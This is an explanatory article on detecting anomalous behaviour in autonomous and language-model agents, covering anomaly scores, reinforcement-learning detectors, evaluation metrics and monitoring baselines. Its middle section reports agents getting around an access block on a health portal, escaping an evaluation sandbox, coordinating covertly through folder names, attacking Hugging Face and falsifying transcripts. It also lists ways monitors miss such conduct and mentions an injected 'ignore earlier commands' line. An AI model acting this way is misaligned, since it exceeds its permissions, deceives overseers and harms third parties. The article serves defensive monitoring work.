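# Detecting unusual behaviour in autonomous agents: Bayesian methods and language models

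## How does unusual behaviour differ from unusual input?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding data that differ markedly from what is considered normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and manufacturers use it to find damaged goods. A newer use is finding unusual behaviour in autonomous agents. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts. Examples include a warehouse robot, a game-playing program that learned by trial and error for reward (reinforcement learning), and a large language model with access to software tools. The ordered record of what an agent observed and did in one task is its trajectory, or trace. A detector of unusual behaviour uses that record to estimate whether the agent acted in a way it normally would not.

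Much of the research on agents is about detecting when an agent's inputs or surroundings have become unfamiliar, rather than when its behaviour is unusual. The two problems overlap, but an agent can handle a strange input well or misbehave on an ordinary one.

### The agent loop

At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$. Its policy, the rule (usually learned) for choosing the next action, takes the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of everything observed and done so far, and gives a probability to each possible action. One action $a_t$ results, the world changes in response, and the change produces the next observation:

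$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = f(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the true state of the world, and $P$ is the world's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after a given action. The function $f$ selects the part of the state the agent can observe. *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same loop for language-model agents, with two extra stages. Software first assembles a context from the instructions, the latest observation and any stored memory, and a parser then turns the model's text into an executable action.

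Suppose a company runs a records agent of this kind with four tools: search (finds records), read (opens a record), summarise (condenses a record) and send (emails a document to an address). An employee asks the agent to email her a summary of one building's maintenance contract. The agent searches for the contract, reads it, summarises it and sends her the summary. Each tool call is an action, and each tool's reply is an observation.

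### Where an anomaly enters

A perception anomaly corrupts the agent's observation, as when scanning software turns a contract into gibberish or a smudged lens blurs a robot's view. An environment anomaly changes $P$, as when a send tool silently starts copying every message to a whole department or gravity changes for a robot. A behavioural anomaly is an unusual choice of action, as when the records agent emails the contract to a stranger even though its observations are accurate and its environment is working normally.

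Reinforcement-learning research has concentrated on observations and dynamics. Danesh and Fern called the two kinds of fault "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues renamed them *sensory* and *semantic* anomalies in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A sensory anomaly is a perturbation of the environment that changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics, while a semantic anomaly is one that changes the transition function $P$. They also point out that one event can be both, since a hailstorm blurs a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

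Both definitions concern the environment, so neither covers a change in the policy itself. The experiments have the same limit. Danesh and Fern ran a fixed policy in its normal environment, then switched to an altered environment at a random moment while the policy kept running. A good score on such a test is evidence that a method can detect a changed environment, but little evidence that it can detect a changed agent.

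*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example of unusual behaviour that doesn't require unusual input. A microdrone should take a certain action with probability 0.1 in every state, but a malfunction in its navigation system makes it take that action with probability 0.9. The paper calls this a policy anomaly. It can occur even when the drone's sensors work properly and its motion follows the usual laws.

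Mechanical faults are harder to classify. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a newer test suite, puts stuck actuators in a separate group of action anomalies. In these cases, the policy issues the right command but the motor fails to carry it out. From the policy's side, the environment has responded differently to an action, so "environment anomaly" seems the better label.

The word "semantic" has more than one meaning in this field. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), a semantic anomaly is an input whose high-level content is unusual, such as a picture of a dog among pictures of cats. This meaning has nothing to do with dynamics. A third meaning, from robotics, comes up below.

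### Behaviour as a probability

*A Unifying Review* defines an anomaly as a data point in a region where the probability density of normal data falls to some threshold $\tau$ or below. To apply this to behaviour, take the sequence of actions as the data point and condition on the task and on what the agent had observed. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline policy, a model of how the agent normally chooses. The anomaly score of a trace with $T$ steps is then

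$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_0(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

and the trace counts as a behavioural anomaly when $S$ exceeds a threshold. Each term is the surprisal of one action: close to zero for an action the baseline makes nearly certain, large for one it makes improbable.

The full probability of a trace would also contain a factor for every observation, but $S$ leaves those factors out. A garbled contract therefore adds nothing to the score by itself, and only an improbable reaction to it does. Conditioning on observations is just as important for actions that look improbable without them. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024), a study of anomalies in decision sequences, gives the example of a ship that leaves the usual route to an island, and notes that bad weather might be the reason. The detour is improbable to someone on shore who has only the track, but it may be normal given the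 storm that the captain could observe.

The baseline also cannot be the agent's present policy, because the microdrone's behaviour is entirely probable under its own faulty policy. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the required kind of comparison for a different purpose. It takes the actions of a language model after further training and computes how improbable they are under the original model, given the same histories. Each action is a string of text, so its surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time.

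Longer traces tend to be less probable even when the behaviour is normal. If an agent chooses evenly between two equally good searches at each of twenty steps, every possible trace has a probability of about one in a million, and none of them is anomalous. The threshold must therefore depend on the number of steps, or the score must be an average per step. Cao and colleagues use mean log-likelihoods.

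### Single steps, contexts and whole sequences

Statisticians who study time series usually distinguish three types of anomaly, and *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives examples of each. One very large card payment is a point anomaly. A temperature of 35 °C is a contextual anomaly in a German winter but normal in summer. A customer who withdraws 500 dollars every day for a week produces a collective anomaly, because each withdrawal would be normal for her on its own but the series is unusual.

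All of these have counterparts in the records agent's behaviour. Sending to an address that appears in no earlier trace is odd as a single step. Sending to a familiar colleague is odd in context if the task asked only for a summary on screen. Opening four hundred contracts one after another in a task about one building can be odd as a sequence, even though each read is ordinary.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for an agent that directs clinic patients to departments. If the agent calls a department tool before the tool that extracts the symptoms, it breaks the usual order. But it can also make its calls in a familiar order and send a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat, which makes no sense for that patient. A detector that checks only the order of calls would miss this second error.

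The microdrone example shows why whole sequences must be assessed as well as single actions. Under the drone's normal policy, the suspect action occurs once in ten steps, so no single occurrence justifies an alarm. Nine occurrences in ten steps have a probability of about nine in a billion under that policy, so taken together they are overwhelming evidence of unusual behaviour. The amount of history in the baseline model therefore matters a great deal. A model that conditions only on the previous call will treat the four-hundredth read like the second.

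### Four combinations of input and behaviour

A detector has nothing unusual to find if the request is ordinary, the contract is legible and the summary goes to the employee who asked for it.

When the scan is unreadable, the agent reports the problem and asks for a better copy. A detector of unusual inputs raises an alarm, which is correct by its definition, although the agent did what its owner would want. A behavioural detector should not raise one, but it may, because the baseline data probably contain few garbled contracts and the value of $\pi_0$ is therefore an extrapolation. Cao and colleagues face this difficulty when they train recurrent neural networks on human choices in psychological tasks and use them to score the choices of language-model agents. The agents reach situations that few or no human participants reached, and the scores there depend on how well the networks generalise.

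Even when the contract is legible, the agent might send a second copy to an outside address. Or the read tool might refuse access to a restricted annex, which happens every day, and the agent might look for a duplicate in another folder. The request, the contract, the refusal and the notice that a message has been sent are all ordinary observations, so a detector that compares inputs with past inputs would miss both behaviours, however good it is.

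Input and behaviour can also be unusual at the same time. A contract might contain a planted line that tells the agent to ignore its earlier commands and forward the file, and the agent might comply. Liu and colleagues describe tool responses of this type as one source of abnormal actions, along with user instructions outside the agent's intended scope. Either detector could catch this, and the input detector could do so before the agent sends the email, but it would need context. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes tool responses that can appear normal in isolation and show an anomaly only when compared with the user's statements and the earlier responses.

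In practice, unusual behaviour and unusual input overlap, because an agent's actions affect what it observes later. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) defines anomalies as deviations from the normal execution of a policy, then detects them by comparing camera images with images from normal runs. This makes sense for a robot arm to the extent that a wrong movement makes the image look wrong, but the records agent's stray email would not show up in an image.

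### Ordinary objects in a misleading scene

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) studied inputs that are odd only in their meaning. They started from reported failures of Tesla cars, including one that reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and others that braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The cars had detected real traffic lights and a real image of a stop sign, but the combination of object and setting misled them. In robotics, such a combination is called a "semantic anomaly".

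The monitor was tested on a simulated car. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of short descriptions, and a language model (text-davinci-003, long since superseded) was prompted to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could cause an error. The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies and wrongly flagged 22% of 1,585 normal observations. The scoring favoured the monitor, because a single alert while an anomaly was in view counted as catching it, whereas false alarms were counted for each observation. But a conventional detector, which measured how far an image's features lay from those of normal driving, caught only 48% under the same rules with almost the same rate of false alarms (21%), so the monitor's advantage looks real. Most of the monitor's mistakes came from the object detector. With correct scene descriptions, the monitor caught every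 anomaly and wrongly flagged 8% of normal observations.

This borderline case still belongs on the input side, because the monitor received descriptions of the scene and no record of the car's actions. The car's behaviour was also normal in the probabilistic sense, because its controller stops for a stop sign and it had detected one, so $S$ would have stayed low while the car stood still on a freeway.

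A second experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues happened to show the reverse, unusual behaviour without unusual input. A simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls, and it failed in roughly 30% of episodes even with no distracting objects on the table. Sometimes it reached repeatedly for empty parts of the table, and nothing in the scene explained why.

### Unusual and harmful are different properties

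Improbable actions can be harmless or even welcome, just as the stopped car's probable action was dangerous. The records agent might discover an index file that leads it to the right contract in two steps instead of the usual ten, and a good behavioural detector would flag the trace. *A Unifying Review* gives the medical example of a long-term survivor of a disease, an anomaly that doctors want to find.

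Harmful habits are a harder case because they look normal. If the records agent attaches the full contract, bank details included, to every summary it sends, the baseline will contain thousands of these attachments and give them a high probability, so no threshold on $S$ will catch them. An anomaly score is a reason to look at a trace, but judging harm requires a further standard, such as a rule about who may receive bank details. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for detecting computer intrusions, applies this distinction by instructing its language-model analyst not to treat a mismatch with similar known-good entities as proof of an anomaly unless the behaviour is itself suspect.

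Some recent work on language-model agents uses "anomaly" for a fault, whether or not the fault is rare. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a completed task as anomalous if a shorter trajectory would have reached the same outcome. An agent that always searches twice needlessly would then be anomalous in every trace, although the probabilistic definition would treat this as its normal behaviour. *OpenClawBench* (2026) also labels anomalies in the process and treats the task's outcome as only one piece of evidence. Such faults are reasonable to want to detect, but a high score on these labels measures fault-finding, and a good detector of improbable behaviour could score badly.

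### Counting hits and false alarms

Whatever the labels mean, researchers mostly report the same handful of measures. Take 1,000 traces of the records agent, 50 of them anomalous, and a detector with these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anomalous traces | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal traces | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of anomalies caught: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal traces flagged: 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all traces that are anomalous, and falls when anomalies become rarer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $p$ and recall $r$:

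$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r} \approx 0.43$$

The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

All the numbers so far were calculated at one threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal traces. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous trace scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. The 50 anomalous and 950 normal traces form 47,500 pairs of one anomalous and one normal trace. A detector that scores the anomalous trace higher in every pair has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has about 0.5.

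Nasvytis and colleagues note that AUROC does not show an operator where to set the threshold, so they also measured how many steps their detectors needed before raising an alarm. For the records agent, this delay can matter more than AUROC, because an alarm raised after the send call is too late to stop the email.

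## What counts as normal for a deployed agent?

### A refused request in June

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was working on a routine research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The task called for publicly available statistics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then obtained both public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the responsible agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had written a small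 test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Trying a second source when the first doesn't help is ordinary research. The agent clearly departed from normal behaviour at the portal, where it was blocked from certain information and then found a way around the block, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Its attempt to get the institute's non-public data was arguably an earlier departure, since the task needed only public figures.

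Nobody noticed the episode at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and staff there found the message in a public inbox the next day. Government systems had not detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why.

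Even afterwards, it was hard to agree on what had been normal. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's contacts with three other Australian bodies, including the Victorian health department, appeared entirely normal. According to TechRadar, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information. A request made with a valid key can be indistinguishable from any other request a server receives.

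### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The second incident began with a test of hacking skill. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck began to look for help outside their tasks. They exchanged messages through an internal service for downloading software packages and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

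The break-in is the obvious departure. An earlier one was a pattern of use, in which agents with separate tasks wrote to each other through a tool for installing software. Staff and security tools at OpenAI picked up parts of this well before July, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows:

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board |
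| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
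| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation, and linked its agents to the intrusion the next day |

OpenAI had a correct alarm two weeks before the break-in, but people investigated it and let the agents continue, possibly because scanning a network can be innocent in a hacking test. The Indian Express reports that METR, an AI safety research organisation, says one way monitoring can fail is that a human reviewer mistakenly clears flagged behaviour.

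### Four patterns that monitors tend to miss

Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss four kinds of behaviour. An agent may make a slow, persistent attempt that never looks dramatic enough to set off an alarm. Several agents may coordinate in a way that is visible only across the group. An agent may also edit its own activity logs, or use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended.

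The message board is an example of a permitted tool used in a strange way. In May the agents posted notes using credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages, so they didn't need a security flaw. After the rebuild in July, they put their messages into the names of new folders. A monitor that checked only whether an agent had permission to use the service would not have flagged this.

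Group patterns can involve hundreds of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. At least one agent's transcript was suspicious on its own. In an excerpt that OpenAI published, the agent reasons that it is attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this is "arguably unauthorized". A monitor would have had good grounds for an alarm from this transcript alone. Arora says that none of the agents looked suspicious individually, which is probably true of a single new folder but goes too far for the full transcripts.

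Sources appear to disagree about whether agents succeeded in falsifying their logs. The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that ExploitGym's automatic scorer would check them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while the Indian Express reports that one in five agents attempted it. OpenAI's technical report states that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These accounts may be compatible, because the technique that Wijk and colleagues describe ran a different command from the one shown in the transcript. A log of the visible command could therefore be unaltered but still misleading.

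Concealment has turned up elsewhere too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the proportion doesn't show how common concealment is among agents in general.

Slow, persistent behaviour is a problem for any detector that assesses one step or one day at a time. The first post on the message board appeared on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Arora describes a related drift in which an agent gains access to more tools and systems over time, and nobody reassesses whether it still needs them for its original job.

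He also proposes that the system treat it as a red flag when an agent is denied access and then tries another way. The rule fits the Medicare case, but if applied literally it would produce many false alarms. The records agent from the earlier example meets a refusal every day, and asking the document's owner for permission also counts as trying another way. A more useful rule would depend on the kind of refusal (a missing page is different from a denied permission) and on whether the second route leads to the same forbidden material.

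### Four places to get a baseline

All of these judgements compare the agent with some standard. For the anomaly score $S$, that standard is the baseline policy $\pi_0$, but the definition of $S$ doesn't specify where $\pi_0$ comes from. An operator could base $\pi_0$ on the agent's own history, similar agents or a policy they trust. They could also compare the agent's actions directly with its stated task.

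An agent's own history is the most familiar baseline. It works well for an agent that does one job for months, like the records agent, where a first email to a stranger would quickly stand out. But a fault that was there from the start would look normal. Many agents also have almost no history. Hugging Face described the intrusion as thousands of actions "across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The operator has to pool the history of such agents by role or configuration, because each instance lasts only hours or minutes.

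A baseline based on the agent's history has a further weakness if the operator keeps updating it. Suppose the records agent opens 5% more contracts each week, and an alarm sounds when a week's total is 50% above the average of the previous four weeks. The total will always be about 13% above that average, so the alarm will never sound, even though after a year the agent will be opening more than twelve times as many contracts as at the start. A fixed baseline would catch this growth, but it would also flag the same growth if the company had taken on more buildings.

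Similar agents can provide a baseline for a newly deployed one. If fifty copies of the records agent handle maintenance questions and one starts opening salary files, comparing it with the other forty-nine shows that this is unusual. But copies of one model share its faults. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents active on the message board had joined the attack, so an agent that declined would have been the outlier among them. Whether joining the attack counts as unusual depends heavily on the choice of peers, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and the 1,200 on the board were a small minority of them.

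Operators can also set a baseline for the systems that agents act on. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A single post reveals little about the agent that wrote it, but a count of the wiki's edits would have been enough to show that something was wrong. This is one way to catch coordination without comparing the agents' transcripts.

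A trusted policy is a model whose behaviour the operator has already checked. The detector gives it the same task and history as the deployed agent and measures the probability it assigns to the agent's next action. Researchers have tried this comparison with reinforcement-learning agents. It needs no record of the agent's past behaviour, and a habit the agent has always had can still score as improbable. But the comparison is only reliable if the trust is justified. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face incident when it ran with reduced safeguards. Used as a trusted policy under those settings, it might have made some of the research model's misconduct look fairly normal. A weaker model could cause the opposite problem by giving a low probability to a good solution that it would never have found.

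A baseline can also come from the stated task, which shows what the agent has reason to do rather than what agents usually do. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives the example of a log entry recording that an agent opened a file, where the assignment helps explain whether the agent had a reason to open it. This comparison best fits the Medicare case, because a request for published spending figures gives an agent no reason to read a server's internal settings, no matter how many agents have done so before.

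Tasks usually specify a goal but not how to reach it. Arora calls the point where an agent exceeds the authority given to it the "delegated-autonomy boundary", and argues that a monitor can be only as good as the boundary it checks against. ExploitGym shows how blurred this boundary can be, because its agents had orders to break into software, but not the software they targeted. Agents can also pick up new tasks as they work. On the message board they accepted assignments from one another, so a detector would have needed a way to identify who was authorised to give instructions.

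### When the model or its tools change

Even a good baseline goes out of date. Suppose the company replaces the model inside the records agent, and the new model usually runs three searches where the old one ran one. Nearly every trace is now improbable under the agent's history, and the operator gets many alarms about a harmless change. A comparison with similar agents fails in the same way if only some of them have the new model. A trusted policy also becomes a worse match, because it behaves like an older system.

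Changes outside the model can matter as much as changes to it. OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's Codex coding product, instead of the generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. The policy $\pi$ therefore belongs to the whole system, and a profile gathered in testing may not apply in deployment even if the model is identical.

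A new tool creates an awkward problem for baselines built from counts. If the records agent has made 10,000 calls and never used a calendar, the calendar's estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. The usual repair is to add one imaginary call to each tool's count. With the calendar as a fifth tool, this gives

$$\hat{p}(\text{calendar}) = \frac{0 + 1}{10{,}000 + 5}, \qquad -\log \hat{p} \approx 9.2$$

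using natural logarithms. A search that accounts for 40% of calls has a surprisal of only 0.9. The first calendar call will look very unusual whether the agent is booking the meeting it was asked to book or snooping on the director's appointments. As the calls accumulate both will look normal, unless the model also takes account of the task and the contents of each call.

The stated task is the baseline least affected by these changes, because a request for a summary means the same thing under a new model. It still needs review when the agent gets a new tool, because someone must decide what the agent may do with it. For the other baselines, an operator can run the new version on a stored set of old tasks before releasing it and build a fresh profile from the results. Any bad behaviour the update introduced would then be recorded as normal, so someone has to examine the differences between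 versions before accepting them. OpenAI's later reviews found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure rose during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, so a profile rebuilt late in that run would have contained more of it than one built early.

### Profiles built for people

Companies already have software that learns their employees' habits and might flag a sign-in from an unfamiliar country even if the password is correct. This approach assumes that each account belongs to one person whose habits change slowly. Even people don't always fit that assumption. A security leader in healthcare told Help Net Security about authorised users who sign in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year.

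Normal behaviour is harder to define for agents than for people. An agent may act under an employee's permissions but visit systems she never uses, so her profile produces false alarms. If the detection software then adds the agent's activity to her profile, it becomes less likely to detect an intruder in her account. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for the package service, so a profile of that account would have mixed the habits of many agents. Working hours and location are useful for profiling people but of little use for software that runs all night in a data centre. Some agents also finish running before anyone can build a profile of them. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine.

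In a survey published in November 2026 by the security company Abnormal AI, 43.6% of 525 cybersecurity professionals found it difficult to define a baseline of normal agent behaviour, according to IT Brew. All the respondents worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the company, said one cause is that organisations lack a good grasp of which agents they have. She also thinks current detection tools "lean more toward human behavior".

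Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies see agent behaviour as an unsolved problem. The survey also measured what respondents believe about their own organisations, and these beliefs are not easy to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, yet 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins and only about half kept them for AI agents. The incidents make the difficulty believable, but the survey does not show how often monitoring fails.

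Just over half of respondents also said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly of any kind. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrative control of several server clusters in under 13 hours.

### Which records to keep

A detector can use only what the operator has logged. For a language-model agent, the log could be anything from a list of tool calls to a complete transcript with the agent's written reasoning, and each kind of information added to the log makes different behaviour detectable.

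| Record | What it makes detectable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and times | An unfamiliar tool, a strange order of calls, four hundred reads in one task | What the agent used the tool for |
| Arguments (what the agent sent to the tool) | An email to a stranger, a message hidden in a folder name | Whether the call succeeded |
| Results | A refusal followed by a second attempt, non-public files in a reply | Why the agent chose that route |
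| Written reasoning | A stated plan to get around a rule, doubts about permission | Anything the agent did not write down |
| Records kept by the systems the agent uses | Actions that are missing from the agent's own transcript | The task behind the action, unless the log includes an identifier for it |

In the Medicare case, a list of tool names might have shown little more than a series of web requests. The arguments and results would have shown the refusal and what the agent did next. Results are also needed to judge the agent fairly, because a second search looks pointless unless you know the first found nothing.

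Written reasoning can expose a plan before the agent acts on it. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were highly explicit about their attempts at deception, and the company has since expanded its monitoring of reasoning. OpenAI claims its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this claim after studying the incident and improving its review methods on the behaviour it found there. An agent that wrote less about its plans would also be harder to catch this way.

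Reasoning and transcripts come from the agent's side, so an operator needs something to check them against. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber advises companies to log every action at the system level, in a store that the agent cannot alter. The alert of 19 July came from a broadly similar record, a log of identity-related calls. However, a security team may see network traffic and not be able to tell which agent produced it, particularly when one agent has started another. Each entry therefore needs to identify the agent, the task and the person whose permissions the agent used.

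Reviewing complete records is also expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity involves 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to the Indian Express. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". This overlooks the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but it fairly describes the Medicare case, in which the evidence was in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone looked.

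## What have detectors for reinforcement-learning agents shown?

Detectors are convenient to test on reinforcement-learning agents because a researcher can train an agent in a simulator, record as many normal runs as the detector needs, cause a fault at a known step and measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. Only a few published tests change the agent's policy rather than its sensors or surroundings, and their results vary much more.

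### Forecasting the next state

The most common method detects anomalies by prediction error. A model learns from normal runs to forecast what the agent will observe next. In deployment, the detector compares each forecast with the real observation and uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

The recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, works this way. The network has a memory of earlier observations, and it produces random samples of the next value rather than a single forecast, so it can represent an environment that is itself partly random. To look further ahead, it treats its own forecasts as if they were observations. The detector runs five such networks and draws eight samples from each. If $f_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $\hat f_t^{(i)}$ is one of the $N = 40$ samples, the score is

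$$A_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert f_t - \hat f_t^{(i)} \right\rVert_1$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all the sensor readings.

Forecasting ten steps ahead also means waiting ten steps to check the forecast, which sets a minimum delay. But a slow drift may be too small to see after one step. Danesh and Fern found that longer forecasts helped with drifting sensors, but averaged over all faults, forecasts of 1, 10 and 20 steps did about equally well. They tested eight kinds of fault in seven simulated environments, and kept the faults mild because a crash is trivial to detect. In a lunar-landing game, for example, the agent's average reward fell from 213 to between 81 and 186. They thought detection could still improve significantly for most kinds of fault.

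Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, gave the forecasting model the agent's action as well as its state. Their detector is called PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It forecasts one step ahead with several networks, each of which gives a probability distribution over the next state. The version in *OOD-RL-Bench* draws samples from every network and keeps the smallest error:

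$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $m$ indexes the networks and $k$ indexes the samples from each. The score is high only if every sampled forecast is far from what happened. Nasvytis and colleagues report that PEDM roughly matched RIQN on Danesh and Fern's faults and did better on almost all of a new set with changed dynamics, such as altered gravity.

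### When the forecast is right and the behaviour is wrong

Giving PEDM the agent's action helps it detect changes in the environment, but also hides changes in the agent's policy. For example, a cart might move one unit left or right at each step, with a normal policy that almost always moves it right. If a faulty policy starts moving it left, PEDM receives the action "left" and forecasts a position one unit to the left. The cart arrives there, so the error is zero.

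RIQN would react differently, because it sees past observations but no actions. If the observations reveal the full state, its forecast approximates

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

This contains the normal policy $\pi_0$ as well as the dynamics $P$. RIQN therefore forecasts a move to the right, and the cart ends up two units from the forecast. In principle, RIQN can detect a changed policy, but it can't tell that change from a strong wind blowing the cart left. Danesh and Fern's tests used a fixed policy, so they don't show how well this would work.

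PEDM's error could also rise if the bad policy takes actions that were rare in the training data, since its forecasts for those actions are extrapolations. But this rise would come from a gap in the model, so training PEDM on a wider range of actions, normally an improvement, would remove the alarm.

The same thing would happen with the records agent. Suppose a model forecasts each tool's reply from the agent's call. If the agent emails a contract to a stranger, the model forecasts a notice that the message has been sent, and that notice arrives. The forecast error is low because the send tool works properly. As long as the environment doesn't change, this error can stay low indefinitely even if the agent's policy is bad.

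### Patterns across several steps

Prediction error can miss environmental faults too. Nasvytis and colleagues pointed out that earlier tests mostly used noise that was independent at each step, whereas a smudge on a camera lens distorts every image in a similar way. They generated persistent noise with an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier ones. The simplest version is

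$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. With $\phi = 0$ the values are unrelated, and with $\phi = 0.95$ each one stays close to the last. The researchers trained agents in environments with unrelated noise, then switched to correlated noise at a random step. They say that they changed only the correlation and kept the magnitude the same.

In the most basic test, nothing happens in the environment and the agent observes only noise. The best forecast of noise that is unrelated from step to step is its average, so the prediction error is the size of the noise, which stays the same when the noise becomes correlated. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when the noise was correlated with the previous step and 0.50 when it was correlated with the step before that, no better than chance. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 across three environments where correlated noise distorted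 the observations, and 0.57 across two where it disturbed the state.

Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, analyses the last ten values of each state variable without making a forecast. It computes many statistics about them, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then turns each variable's statistics into an anomaly score. The forest consists of many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data in two at a random cut-off on one of the statistics. An unusual point ends up alone after only a few splits, so a short average path through the trees means a high score. DEXTER averages the scores of all the variables.

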